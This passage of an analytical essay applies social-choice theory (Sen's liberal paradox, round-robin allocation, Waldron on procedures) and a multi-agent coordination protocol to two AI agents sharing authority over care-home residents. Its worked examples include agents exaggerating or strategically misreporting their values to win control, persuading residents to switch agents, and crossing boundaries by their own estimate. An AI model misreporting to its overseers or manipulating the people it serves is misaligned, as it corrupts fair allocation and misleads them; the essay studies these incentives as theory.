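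Disagreement also affects how hard an agent works. *The Limits of Authority* (Van den Steen, 2007) shows that if effort achieves more when the decision is right, people work harder to carry out their own decisions. This could still apply to A and B, since B has little reason to work hard at a supervision plan it considers harmful. In the same model, delegation makes coordination harder, so an agent that works harder in its own domain may coordinate less well with its neighbour.

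### What the residents want

The residents have to live with the sensors, and neither agent does. If the people most affected by a decision have the best claim to it, each resident could choose which agent looks after her, and both agents already know which one she would choose.

Letting each resident choose an agent avoids comparing how strongly A and B care, and it fits the stricter reading of Kant, on which each resident has authority over her own home. But it may conflict with the other criteria. If residents 1 to 5 want B and residents 6 to 10 want A, their wishes produce the worst division in the table, with 5 points for each agent. Both agents would do better by fighting, so some of the reasons for respecting the boundary would be weaker. The residents could still be right, because the points measure only what A and B think is good for the residents. A resident who has chosen an agent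 also has a complaint of her own if the other one intervenes.

Residents' wishes can also change, and an agent that knows every fact knows what would change them. A could spend its effort persuading B's residents to switch instead of fitting sensors in their homes. Letting residents choose only once a year, for example, would limit this. Some residents may be too ill to choose, and the agents would need another criterion for them. A and B might also not agree to let wishes decide, which raises the separate problem of who settles the assignment.

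### Whether full knowledge stops exaggeration

Suppose the care company assigns each resident to the agent that reports the higher value and tosses a coin if the reports are equal. A could claim to value residents 6 to 10 at 6 each and get all ten residents. B could do the same with residents 1 to 5. If both report the highest permitted number for every resident, the company tosses a coin for each one, and each agent expects 15 points instead of 25.

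The company could ignore the agents' reports if it knew both agents' values. When only the agents know them, each can tell when the other is lying, but if they accuse each other, the company can't tell which to believe.

Full knowledge can make matters worse. The company might give each agent 30 points to divide among the residents, so that neither can claim to care a lot about everyone. If both report honestly, each gets residents it values at 25 points. But if A knows B's values and knows that B will report them honestly, it can put slightly more than 1 point on each of residents 1 to 5 and slightly more than 5 on each of four others. A then gets nine residents, worth 29 points to it, and B gets 5 points of value.

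Payments can make honesty worthwhile. In the simplest version, the agent that gets a resident pays whatever the other agent loses. A would then pay 5 to get resident 6, who is worth only 1 to it, so it would not exaggerate. Bester shows that payments based on this idea can lead to the same assignment as full knowledge would, as long as neither agent's ranking of the options depends on anybody's private information. A and B meet this condition, but the payments have to be in something they both value.

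Even honest reports can be hard to compare. If A used a scale on which its values were 50 and 10, adding up the points would assign it every resident, though it might not care any more than before. A developer could also build an agent that really does care ten times as much about everything. Full knowledge of that agent's values would reveal no lie, and a rule that rewards intensity would encourage other developers to build similar agents.

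### Taking turns

The agents could avoid most of these comparisons by taking turns to pick residents. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) is about groups that must make several decisions, each of which affects everyone. In the paper's example, Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Indian, but Bob may accept an Italian dinner if he can choose the film afterwards.

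A round-robin method puts the participants in a fixed order. They take turns picking an undecided issue and settling it however they like, until no issues remain. If A and B do this for the ten residents, A picks from residents 1 to 5 and B from 6 to 10, and each ends up with 25 points. Neither has to report a number, and an agent that cared ten times as much about everything would gain no advantage, because its order of preference would be the same.

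Conitzer and colleagues measure fairness against a proportional share, which is 1/n of what a participant would get by deciding everything alone. For A and B, this is 30/2 = 15. No method can always guarantee it, because if there is only one issue, somebody may get nothing. The round-robin method does provide two weaker guarantees:

- Each participant would have at least a proportional share if one more issue went their way.
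- Each participant gets at least their "round robin share", which is what they would get if they picked last and every issue they did not pick was worth nothing to them.

With two agents, A's first pick is worth at least as much to it as its second-favourite resident, its second pick at least as much as its fourth-favourite, and so on. A's ten values, from highest to lowest, are 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth add up to 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 13, so A gets at least 13 points whatever B's values are. If B picked first and had the same preferences, A would get exactly 13 and B would get 17. A coin toss would be a fair way to decide who picks first.

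These guarantees are weaker than they sound when the agents care mainly about the same person. If resident 1 were worth 30 points to each agent and the others nothing, the agent that picked second would get nothing. The outcome would still satisfy the first guarantee, since one more issue going that agent's way would give it all 30 points, but the agent would prefer a contest it might win.

Full knowledge also lets an agent pick strategically. Suppose there are only four residents and A picks first:

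| Resident | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

If both agents always pick their favourite, A gets residents 1 and 3, B gets 2 and 4, and each has 7 points. But A knows that B places little value on resident 1, so A can take resident 2 first and still get resident 1 later. B then picks resident 3, A picks resident 1, and A finishes with 9 points to B's 6, which is still more than B's round robin share of 5.

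An agent should also pick the residents for whom its choice makes the most difference, and these may not be the residents with the best prospects. If a resident's life would be worth 20 points to A with supervision and 19 without it, A gains only 1 point by controlling her care. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) describes a version of the method in which each agent picks the issue with the largest gap between its best and worst outcomes. This version also works when some outcomes have negative values, as supervision often does for B.

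A more serious problem is that the agents may miss compromises. Conitzer and colleagues imagine two people and two issues. On each issue, one option gives 1 point to one person and nothing to the other, and a compromise gives both 2/3. If they take turns, each picks the issue that can give them the full point and ends up with 1. Compromising on both issues would have given each of them 4/3. A and B could lose out the same way if they both thought sensors without an overnight carer were nearly as good as their own first choice.

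One way to find such compromises is to choose the outcome with the largest product of everyone's points, known as the maximum Nash welfare solution. In this example it selects both compromises, because 4/3 × 4/3 is more than 1 × 1. It satisfies the first round-robin guarantee and never selects an outcome that everyone could improve on. The outcome also stays the same if an agent multiplies all its values by ten. But whoever applies the method needs to know how much each agent values every option, so an agent can again gain by misreporting how much it values one resident compared with another. The method also decides what happens in each home, which leaves A and B with no domains of their own.

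## When keeping to one's domain leaves every agent worse off

Two agents can each do what they think best within their own domain and still end up with a result that both like less than another available one. The missed compromises described above are one example. A theorem by the economist Amartya Sen implies that no fixed assignment of domains to two or more agents can rule this out. Sen was writing about personal freedom and people who care about their neighbours' private choices, not about AI agents.

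### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the idea that some choices are a person's own business. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most of your neighbours would like them white. Sen considers rules that turn everyone's rankings of the options into one social ranking, and he sets three conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people happen to have. ("Domain" is a mathematical term here and has nothing to do with A's five residents.)
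- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have a pair of options over which they are decisive, so that the social ranking of those two options follows their preference.

The social ranking also must not contain a cycle, because every option in the cycle would be worse than some other and there might be no best option. Sen proved that no rule can meet all these conditions. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of lecture slides with the same title as Sen's article, gives every individual a decisive pair, but the proof needs only two people to have one.

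Sen's example involves a prude, a lewd reader and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There are three options:

- a: Prude reads the book.
- b: Lewd reads the book.
- c: Nobody reads it.

Prude ranks the outcomes c, a, b, from best to worst, because he would rather read the book himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd ranks them a, b, c, because he would enjoy the book but would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more.

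The choice between Prude reading the book (a) and nobody reading it (c) is Prude's business, and Prude prefers c, so society must prefer c to a. The choice between Lewd reading it (b) and nobody reading it is Lewd's business, and Lewd prefers b, so society must prefer b to c. But both of them prefer a to b, so society must too. As Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* points out, society's preferences then form a cycle, with c preferred to a, a to b, and b to c.

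The proof does not depend on the book. Suppose one person is decisive between x and y, and another between z and w. From best to worst, the first ranks the options w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. Society's preferences then form a cycle: it prefers x to y because the first person does, y to z because both do, z to w because the second person does, and w to x because both do. If the two pairs share one option, the cycle is shorter, as with the book. If both people are decisive over the same pair, disagreeing about it is enough to produce a contradiction.

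### Agents that care about every domain

Prude and Lewd get into trouble because each cares about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book and neither would have reason to object. One might conclude that each should stop caring about what the other reads.

A and B cannot take this advice. An impartially benevolent agent cares about everyone, including people in another agent's domain, so it has the kind of preference that causes the problem in Sen's example. If it stopped caring about a resident once she was in the other agent's domain, it would no longer be impartial.

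Suppose agent A decides whether resident 1 is supervised, and agent B decides whether resident 2 is. A values supervision at 1 point for resident 1 and 3 points for resident 2. B values leaving them unsupervised at 3 points for resident 1 and 1 point for resident 2.

| Resident 1 | Resident 2 | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Unsupervised | 1 | 1 |
| Unsupervised | Supervised | 3 | 3 |
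| Supervised | Supervised | 4 | 0 |
| Unsupervised | Unsupervised | 0 | 4 |

A gets 1 point more by supervising resident 1, whatever B does, and B gets 1 point more by leaving resident 2 unsupervised, whatever A does. If each follows its own judgment in its own domain, each gets 1 point, but each would get 3 if both did the opposite. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents can see the whole table, but knowing the payoffs does not lead them to the better outcome.

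The table also contains Sen's cycle. A has the say over resident 1, so A's preference ranks supervising only resident 1 above supervising nobody. B has the say over resident 2, so B's preference ranks supervising nobody above supervising only resident 2. But both agents prefer supervising only resident 2 to supervising only resident 1.

As with the badly drawn boundary in the ten-resident case, both agents would do better by fighting, which would net each about 1.75 points.

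### Moving the boundary

Swapping the residents solves the problem here, as it did in Bester's example, and each agent then gets 3 by following its own judgment. A swap would also break the cycle in Sen's example. If Lewd decided whether Prude read the book, and Prude decided whether Lewd did, society would prefer a to c, c to b and a to b, so Prude would have to read it. Few people would accept this, because Prude has a special claim to decide what he reads. A and B have no such claim to a particular resident, so they can swap more freely, at least if the residents did not choose their agents.

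But whether the new boundary helps depends on the agents' values, which may change with the residents' health. If A came to value supervision at 3 for resident 1 and at 1 for resident 2, and B's values also reversed, the new boundary would give each agent 1 point and the old one would give each 3. Sen's theorem shows that any assignment of domains to two agents has this problem. It makes each agent decisive over some pair of outcomes, so for some possible values it conflicts with something both agents prefer. Giving A the whole building would avoid the conflict, since A could not prefer anything to its own choice, but B would have no reason to accept that.

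The theorem shows that such values exist, but not how common they are. Suppose A and B disagree about every resident, and someone draws the boundary without considering how much each agent cares. If each agent has one resident and all the stakes are independent, A cares more about B's resident than its own half the time, and B cares more about A's resident half the time, so both would gain from a swap in a quarter of cases. With two residents each, both could gain by swapping one resident for another in about 58% of cases. Real stakes are probably not independent. A resident in a serious condition may matter more to both agents, which makes swaps that help both less likely.

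An assignment chosen to fit the agents' current values does better. When each home has two options and values add up across homes, Bester's rule of giving each resident to the agent with more at stake avoids leaving both agents worse off. With three options, every way of dividing the residents may miss a compromise, such as sensors alone, that both agents would prefer. Splitting each home's decision in two can fix some of these cases, but the same split would be wrong for other values.

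So full knowledge helps whoever draws the boundary choose a good one for today, but the agents would need a new one whenever the values changed enough. They would also find it harder to rely on a boundary that moves often.

### Giving up a right or accepting the loss

Economists and philosophers argued about Sen's theorem for decades. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) reviews two main rounds of the debate, with contributions from 1971 and 1996. Some of the best-known replies change what it means to have a right.

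Allan Gibbard proposed in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) that rights should be alienable. On his account, a person waives a right when using it would set off a chain of other people's rights and unanimous preferences that leaves her with something no better than what she rejected. If Prude uses his right to avoid reading the book, Lewd will use his own right to read it, which Prude likes even less. Prude therefore waives his right and reads the book, which both prefer to Lewd reading it.

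The same reasoning applies to the two residents. Suppose the agents are supervising only resident 2, so each has 3 points. A could raise its score to 4 by also supervising resident 1. But B would then use its right to stop supervising resident 2, leaving A with 1 point, so A waives its right over resident 1. B waives its right over resident 2 for a similar reason.

Gibbard's rule says what society should choose, but it does not explain why either agent would go along with it. If B were going to supervise resident 2 anyway, A would do better to supervise both residents. The rule works only if each agent's restraint depends on the other's, as it can when they deal with each other repeatedly. If A breaks the arrangement, it gets 4 once and 1 in every later period, compared with 3 in every period for keeping it. Keeping it is at least as good when

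3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. This is easier to meet than the 2/3 that A needed earlier to stay out of B's domain. Agents that meet only once would need a bargain that someone can enforce.

In later work, Sen doubted that such bargains were a good solution. Someone would have to check that Prude was reading, and Lewd might decide that Prude's reading was none of his business and so not want the deal. Sen thought the unanimous preference should sometimes count for less because it came from meddling. This argument is less convincing for A and B, since A's preference about resident 2 comes from concern for her welfare.

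A better reason to be wary of the agents' unanimity is that the residents may not share it. By A's estimate, when the agents move from 1 point each to 3 points each, resident 1 loses one point and resident 2 gains three. By B's estimate, resident 1 gains three and resident 2 loses one. The agents agree that the residents gain 2 points in total and that one resident loses, but they disagree about which one. To benefit B's resident, A would have to do something it thinks leaves its own resident worse off. If A owes resident 1 special care because nobody else may step in, it may have to refuse, whereas an agent that considers only the total would accept.

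Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denied that rights rank outcomes. He thought that people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and that a social ranking applies only to the options that remain. Prude declines the book, which removes a, and Lewd reads it, which removes c. Only b is left, so there is no cycle.

Nozick's reply removes the contradiction, but Prude and Lewd are still left with b when both prefer a, and A and B still get 1 point each. Nozick would let them trade the use of their rights, but he accepts the loss if they don't. Someone who values domains for their own sake might accept it too. But if the only reason for a domain is that it helps A and B do more good, it is harder to defend when both think it does less.

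Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura also separated rights from rankings in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992). In their example, two people each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing what the other will wear. The first wants the shirts to match and the second wants them to differ. The first ends up in blue and the second in white, so the first would rather have worn white. In Sen's terms, this outcome violates her right, because it differs from one she prefers only in the colour of her own shirt. But nobody stopped her from wearing white. Gaertner and colleagues therefore describe a right as a person's freedom to choose among certain actions. They represent it with a game form, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination.

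This is close to what a domain gives an agent. A has the right to choose whether to supervise resident 1, without interference from B. But Gaertner and colleagues accepted that their new definition does not remove the conflict with unanimous preferences. The table of four outcomes above is already a game form, and each agent still does best by choosing the action that leads to 1 point.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody else has the power to interfere with you at will. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this account is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and conflicts with the Pareto condition in the same way. A boundary based on the agents' independence from each other, as in the Kantian argument, would probably conflict with it too.

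### When the agents see the options differently

The shirt example also raises a problem that doesn't involve unanimity. If both people knew everything, the one who wants to match would change her shirt, the other would change his in response, and they would never settle. Gibbard had noticed that rights can conflict with each other in this way.

Something similar could happen to A and B. Suppose A wants the residents of two neighbouring flats to have the same care, because it thinks unequal care is unfair. B wants exactly one of them to have an overnight carer, who can listen out for both. If both residents have a carer, B sends resident 2's away. A then sends resident 1's away, B brings one back for resident 2, and A brings one back for resident 1, so both residents have a carer again.

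*Diversity and rights*, by the philosophers Hun Chung and Brian Kogelmann, avoids this problem by giving people a right only when their preference is unconditional. In the paper's model, each person has a sphere and may see the options in her own way. She has a right to x over y if three things are true:

- As she sees them, x and y differ only within her own sphere.
- She prefers what x puts in her sphere to what y puts there, whatever happens outside it.
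- Everyone who sees x or y differently from her likes x at least as much as y.

People who see both options exactly as she does may object as much as they like, and she still gets her way.

These rights never produce a cycle if everyone sees the options alike, but if people may see them in any way at all, four people and four options are enough to produce one. In the paper's example, each of the four has a right to one step of the cycle, and the only person who objects to that step sees it the same way as the right's holder. Cycles are also impossible when people see the options differently but agree about whose sphere is whose, meaning that if one person sees two options as differing only within her own sphere, everyone else also sees them as differing only within hers. At least one option then remains that nobody's right rules out.

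For A and B, this adds some support to the earlier case for dividing the building by resident. But under the definition, the agents lose rights where they most need them. Suppose A sees a door sensor as medical equipment and B sees it as surveillance. A has a right to fit one in its own resident's home only if B likes the result at least as much as leaving the door alone. B doesn't, so A has no such right. This prevents a cycle, but the agents still have to decide whether to fit the sensor.

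Letting an agent decide only when its preferences are unconditional causes similar trouble. An agent that looks after a whole building may often want one resident's care to depend on another's. If agent A wants an overnight carer for resident 1 only when resident 2 has none, A has no right under this rule to decide whether resident 1 gets a carer, even though resident 1 is in A's domain.

The paper's proofs also omit the Pareto condition, so its hopeful result does not resolve Sen's paradox. In the two-resident case, A and B see the same options and have unconditional preferences, so their rights do not create a cycle, and exercising them gives each resident 1 point.

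Dividing authority by question creates another risk, even when nobody is ranking outcomes. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) extends Sen's result to groups that judge connected claims. Some members have the right to settle certain claims, perhaps because they are experts. Under plausible conditions, giving such rights to two or more members conflicts with the principle that the group accepts whatever every member accepts.

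For example, suppose that A settles questions of risk and B settles what each level of risk calls for:

| Claim | A's judgment | B's judgment | Official judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's risk of falling is unacceptable | Yes | No | Yes, because A decides |
| If the risk is unacceptable, she should have an overnight carer | No | Yes | Yes, because B decides |
| She should have an overnight carer | No | No | No, because both agree |

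Each agent is consistent, but the official judgments contradict each other. Dietrich and List show that the conflict disappears if the claims that different members control are unconnected, if members hold no view on claims that others control, or if they defer to the others' judgments. A and B have views on everything and don't change them, so only the first condition is promising. This is another reason to divide the work by resident, since a judgment about resident 1 usually implies nothing about resident 2.

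### Spillovers and disapproval

In the two-resident case, supervising resident 1 does not affect resident 2. B loses points only because it disapproves of how A treats resident 1. A spillover, by contrast, occurs when an action taken entirely within one domain affects another. If an alarm in resident 1's flat wakes resident 2 next door, A has affected B's resident without leaving its own domain.

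Economists often call both disapproval and spillovers externalities, because both leave someone worse off by their own estimate. A boundary has to treat them differently. If disapproval counted as crossing the boundary, A could do nothing in its own domain that B disliked, and B would control both domains. But if spillovers never counted, A could put a sensor on its side of the wall that picked up every movement in resident 2's flat.

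One way to tell them apart is to ask what would remain if nobody had an opinion about the action. The alarm would still wake resident 2, but B's loss over resident 1 would vanish. Agents that know every empirical fact will agree about whether the alarm wakes resident 2, though they may disagree about how much it matters.

Spillovers are usually the bigger problem for selfish neighbours, who don't mind what happens next door until it affects them. Impartial agents are in nearly the opposite position. Suppose A thinks supervision with a loud alarm benefits resident 1 by 1 point, but both agents think the lost sleep harms resident 2 by 2 points. A also cares about resident 2, so it would turn the alarm down without B asking. A spillover causes conflict between impartial agents only when they value it differently. For example, if resident 1's carer can hear resident 2 moving about at night, A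 may think this makes resident 2 safer while B thinks it invades her privacy.

Moving the boundary also works better against spillovers than against disapproval. If the effects are confined to two neighbouring flats, putting both under one agent leaves no spillover between domains. The other agent can still disapprove, because A and B care about both residents whoever is in charge of them.

Harms that come only from a person's opinion are harder to classify. Suppose resident 2 lies awake because she hates the idea that her neighbour is under surveillance. Counting her distress as a spillover would let people extend their control by becoming upset, and would give B a reason to upset her. Ignoring it seems harsh, since a sleepless night is bad for her whatever caused it. If noise kept her awake, B could move her to a quieter flat, but that wouldn't help here.

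An agent can also affect another by using resources the other needs. If A books the only overnight carer in the district, B may be unable to carry out its own plan for resident 2, even if it has no objection to what the carer does for resident 1. This kind of spillover is usually easier to measure than lost sleep.

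## Who decides where a boundary runs

B may complain when A's alarm wakes resident 2, but not merely because it dislikes how A looks after resident 1. To apply this rule, the agents must agree on which effects count as harm. They agree that lost sleep does, but disagree about whether being overheard by a carer at night harms resident 2. Agents that disagree about what helps people will often disagree about what harms them, and therefore about where a boundary should run.

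Domains were attractive because they would let A and B work without settling their disagreement. They achieve very little if A and B have to settle it before they can draw the boundary.

### The regress objection

The agents could draw the boundary by a procedure such as a vote or a ruling by the care company. But they may also disagree about which procedure to use, and then about how to choose one. The philosopher Thomas Christiano raised this objection against the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that people who disagree about justice should decide what to do by fair procedures. Christiano says that if every dispute has to go to a higher procedure, "we will be unable to stop the regress" (quoted in Waldron 2006, *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*). Zurn describes a similar problem for constitutions. A legitimate constitution would need democratic approval, that approval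 would need a procedure, and the procedure would also need democratic approval.

Waldron replies that Christiano has not shown that the regress does any harm. It is harmless if the agents reach a question they agree on, because they can stop there. If A and B had an independent one-in-three chance of agreeing at each level, they would need three levels on average. But the levels are unlikely to be independent, because both agents know which procedures would give A the final say over resident 6. If each judges a procedure only by the boundary it would produce, they will have the same argument at every level.

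### Mice in another agent's domain

Suppose mice have moved into the walls of flats 6 to 10, which are in B's domain, and B plans to lay a poison that takes several days to kill them. Both agents think getting rid of the mice would do the residents 2 points of good. But A also counts the suffering and death of each mouse as a loss of 0.2, so with 40 mice it scores the poison at 2 − 8 = −6. B gives the mice no weight and scores the poison at +2.

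More facts won't help. Whether a mouse can feel pain is presumably a non-moral fact, so both agents know the answer. If it can, B can accept that the poison hurts the mouse and still deny that this pain matters.

The agents also disagree about whether the boundary protects B's decision. B sees the mice as part of the building, like the wiring, so it treats A's objection as mere disapproval. A sees them as individuals with interests, and thinks B is harming a third party. The mice would suffer even if nobody had an opinion about the poison, but that doesn't settle the disagreement, because B would say their suffering affects nobody who counts.

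The criteria for assigning domains have the same problem. If the decision goes to the agent with more at stake, A gets it by 6 to 2, and B will object that A's 6 points are not a loss to anyone who matters. The rule also favours agents that care about more creatures. If 10,000 insects live in the walls, an agent that counts each of them at 0.01 has 100 points at stake and gets the decision over both A and B. But a rule that ignores such stakes favours whichever agent cares about the fewest creatures, so it isn't neutral either.

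Voting has a similar difficulty, which Waldron discusses in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, a chapter of *Law and Disagreement* (1999). When only men can vote, a majority of men plausibly has no moral right to decide for everyone whether women may vote, but it doesn't follow that a king or a court has that right. Waldron thinks such a society is in a "legitimacy-free zone", where people can only hope that a legitimate system somehow emerges. On his reasoning, even a vote to include women would be tainted, because women took no part in it.

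A and B cannot decide neutrally whether to give the mice a representative with a vote, because including one would concede A's point and leaving the mice out would concede B's. Women who gained the vote could at least confirm or reject the system for themselves afterward, but mice will never be able to.

If the agents can't decide, B will presumably lay the poison, because the walls are in its domain. A would then have to stand by while B did something A considers seriously wrong. A would probably call this an emergency and want an exception to the boundary.

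### Emergencies

Some exceptions are uncontroversial. If resident 6 has stopped breathing and A could get help to her first, both agents agree that A should do it. It is hard to write an exception that covers this case without letting either agent cross the boundary whenever it chooses.

Suppose each agent may cross the boundary whenever it estimates that staying out would mean a loss of more than 4 points. If A estimates each loss at 3 points and B estimates it at 5, A never crosses and B always does. B then has the final say over all ten residents, and A would do better in an open contest. Neither agent is lying about its scores, so knowing each other's values doesn't help.

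Even a much higher threshold could let A cross the boundary to save mice. Both agents might score a resident's death at 50 and hardly anything else above 40, but if there were 300 mice in the walls, A would score their loss at 60.

Waldron rejects a similar rule for legislatures, under which a law stands unless it violates rights. People disagree about whether a given law violates rights, so the rule reopens the dispute the legislature had just settled. He traces the point to Thomas Hobbes.

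An exception based on a fact that both agents can check treats them equally. They might agree that either may enter any flat where somebody has stopped breathing, or has lain on the floor for half an hour without help. Agents with full empirical knowledge would never disagree about whether either of these had happened. But they would need to avoid words such as "neglect" and "serious harm", which they could apply differently to the same flat.

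Human lawmakers leave cases off such lists because they can't foresee them. A and B could foresee every case, but going through them one by one would mean arguing about individual outcomes again, as they did before they had a boundary. They would probably agree quickly on some cases, such as breathing, but never on others, such as mice.

A third party could rule on cases that aren't on the list, but it might take too long.

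| What permits a crossing | Who can cross | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The crossing agent's own estimate | Whichever agent scores losses higher | The other agent's boundary no longer protects it |
| A fact both agents can check | Either agent, in the same circumstances | It leaves out emergencies that the agents couldn't agree to list |
| A third party's ruling | Whichever agent the third party favours | It may come too late |

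This Is Common Sense's web page *John Locke* reprints a passage in which the seventeenth-century philosopher allows a person under attack to kill the attacker, because the attacker "allows not time to appeal to our common judge" and nobody can restore a lost life. Locke was writing about self-defence, but A and B could adapt the idea. Either could cross the boundary when a listed fact holds, do only what is needed to prevent irreversible harm, and leave everything else to a third party.

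By the same idea, a third party might tell B to wait a week before laying poison for the mice, since waiting would be only a small setback for B and the poison can't be undone. But if A could get a delay just by asking for one, it could hold up every irreversible decision in B's domain, including a resident's operation.

### A common judge

Hobbes thought that people could escape constant conflict only by submitting to a sovereign with the final say. Like a baseball umpire, a sovereign is useful to A and B if it gives one answer that both of them follow, even if it is wrong about supervision. If the care company has the final say, the agents can stop fighting over resident 6 even though at least one of them thinks the company is wrong.

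Full knowledge makes it harder to choose the judge. Human litigants may accept a judge with a reputation for fairness without knowing how she will decide their case. A and B would know every ruling each candidate would make, so each would nominate judges who favour what it favours, long life for A and independence for B.

The judge may also have to rule on its own authority. If B claims that the care company has no right to decide about resident 6, the company itself hears the complaint. Waldron argues that no system can avoid this. Unless appeals go on forever, someone makes the final decision, and in making it they also rule on whether their own view is acceptable. Judges on a panel can disagree too, and *Five to Four* observes that in most appellate courts they then settle important questions by majority vote.

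Locke, unlike Hobbes, wanted the supreme power to have limits. On Waldron's reading, Locke's legislature is supreme but may not invade people's natural rights, and no higher court enforces this. Locke relied on legislators and citizens to understand the limits, and allowed citizens to rebel in extreme cases. Where no judge on earth can decide whether a case is extreme, he says in *Second Treatise of Government*, the appeal lies to God, and each person can judge only in their "own conscience" whether to make it. His example is the biblical leader Jephtha, who appeals by leading out his army. A and B would likewise return to the contest whenever one of them thought the company had gone too far.

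### Waldron's case for procedure

For Waldron, the circumstances of politics are a felt need for a common decision and disagreement about what it should be. In *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, Latham-Gambi (2020) argues that the need is more fundamental than the disagreement. People can often agree to disagree about theory, he says, but not about what to do together. Domains let A and B agree to disagree about much of what they do, too. Resident 1 can have sensors while resident 6 has none, so the agents don't need a common policy on sensors, but they do need to agree on who has the final say over resident 6.

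Waldron thinks people should set aside their own ideas of justice when they choose a procedure for settling such questions. Otherwise, a libertarian would want whichever constitution leads to free-market laws, a social democrat would want the one that leads to more egalitarian laws, and they could never agree on one. Waldron prefers majority voting to Hobbes's method because it gives "equal weight to each person's view" (quoted in Eisgruber, 2002, *Democracy and Disagreement*).

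A group can vote on whether to keep voting. Waldron says this doesn't give voting a special status, because the group is using the procedure it is "stuck with for the time being". By the same reasoning, if the care company already settles disputes about the rota, A and B could let it settle the boundary too, without agreeing that it is the best judge.

Majority voting itself is less useful to A and B, because two voters who disagree always tie. If the care company had a third vote, it would decide every dispute between them, so they would again have a common judge. More agents would break the tie without the company, but a developer could then win votes by running more copies of its own agent.

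Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, finds an inconsistency in Waldron's position. He attributes three claims to Waldron:

- A fair majority procedure can give political decisions authority.
- People can reasonably disagree with any view of what fairness, justice or legitimacy requires.
- Political power is legitimate only if it has a basis that nobody could reasonably object to.

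If the last two claims are true, no political power is legitimate, which contradicts the first. Estlund would give up the second claim and say that some objections to fair procedures are unreasonable, even when the people making them are neither crazy nor vicious. In *Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, Christiano also questions whether so much disagreement is reasonable.

In reply to an earlier version of Estlund's comments, Waldron suggested that a state may enforce a law even against people who reasonably reject the procedure behind it and so have no duty to obey. Estlund answers that if this is allowed, the state could have enforced the best law from the start, without a procedure. The same argument applies to A and B. If A may force B to accept a vote that B reasonably rejects, it is hard to see why A may not force B to accept the sensors without a vote.

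Estlund also doubts that fairness explains why people like voting. A coin toss is equally fair, but nobody thinks it is a proper way to make laws. Waldron had argued that a vote gives each person a better chance of deciding the outcome than picking one person's view at random. If three people are each as likely to vote one way as the other, each has a 1/2 chance of deciding the outcome in a vote and a 1/3 chance in a random pick. Estlund doesn't see why this makes voting fairer. He thinks a better explanation is that discussion among many different people tends to produce wiser decisions.

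A and B have no new facts to share with each other, so discussion could make their decisions wiser only by improving their moral judgment. If there is nothing to discover about how much weight independence should get, voting would be no better than flipping a coin.

### Whether procedures are easier to agree on

People often accept a procedure because they don't know how it will treat them. Two football captains can agree to toss a coin because neither knows how it will land. If A and B knew the effect of every action, they would know how the coin would land and who would win each vote. Agreeing on a procedure might then seem no easier for them than agreeing on the outcome.

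Agents can agree on a procedure more easily if it covers many disputes. Suppose there are ten, each worth 3 points to each agent, and an open contest over any one of them nets each agent 0.75. An agent that knows the procedure will rule against it gets nothing, so it won't accept the procedure for that dispute alone. But contests over all ten would net each agent only 7.5 points, so both should accept any procedure under which each wins at least three disputes, even if they know every ruling in advance. They may disagree about which of these procedures is best, but each would do better under the other's favourite than by fighting.

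This works less well when one dispute matters far more than the rest. If one is worth 21 points and the other nine are worth 1 point each, the total is still 30, but the agent that loses the large dispute has to win at least eight of the small ones. The mice could be the large dispute for A.

An agent can also follow a procedure without changing its mind. Waldron discusses Richard Wollheim's paradox, in which a citizen votes against a policy, loses, and then seems to believe both that the policy should be enacted and that it shouldn't. Waldron thinks this tension arises in any political theory that covers both what should be done and how to decide when people disagree. B can comply with a ruling that resident 6 should have sensors while believing that she shouldn't. A and B would agree on the outcome only if at least one of them changed its value estimate.

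### A protocol for AI agents in conflict

Software designers face a practical version of this problem when agents with different principals share the same files, budget or building. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, describe a protocol for such agents, which they released in April 2026. The name stands for Multi-Principal Agent Coordination. A program called the coordinator handles the messages between agents. If A and B used the protocol, a dispute over the front door of flat 6 might go like this:

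1. A declares that it intends to fit a sensor, and lists the door among the things it will change. B declares a plan to refit the same door without any devices.
2. The coordinator compares the two lists and finds the door on both.
3. It sends the agents a conflict report, which gives the type and severity of the conflict and names everyone involved.
4. Each agent replies that it has seen the report, accepts it or disputes it. They can also give reasons and try to reach a compromise.
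5. If they fail, one of them escalates the conflict to an arbiter, whose ruling is binding. The coordinator rejects rulings from anyone without the authority to make them.
6. If nobody resolves the conflict within a time limit, the coordinator freezes the door and rejects further changes to it.

An agent can't appoint itself arbiter, because the coordinator grants only the roles that the session's rules allow, but someone has to write those rules. Qian and colleagues say that principals who can't agree about a conflict need a policy or an arbiter they have already agreed on. The protocol helps them carry out such an agreement but doesn't specify how to reach one.

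The coordinator also finds only the overlaps that appear in the agents' lists. If B lists the wall cavities and A lists the mice, the lists don't overlap, so the coordinator reports no conflict. A could list the wall cavities too, but then any agent could start a dispute over another's domain by naming something inside it. Freezing also favors whichever agent wants things left as they are. Freezing the walls would save the mice, as A wants, and freezing the door would keep the sensor out, as B wants.

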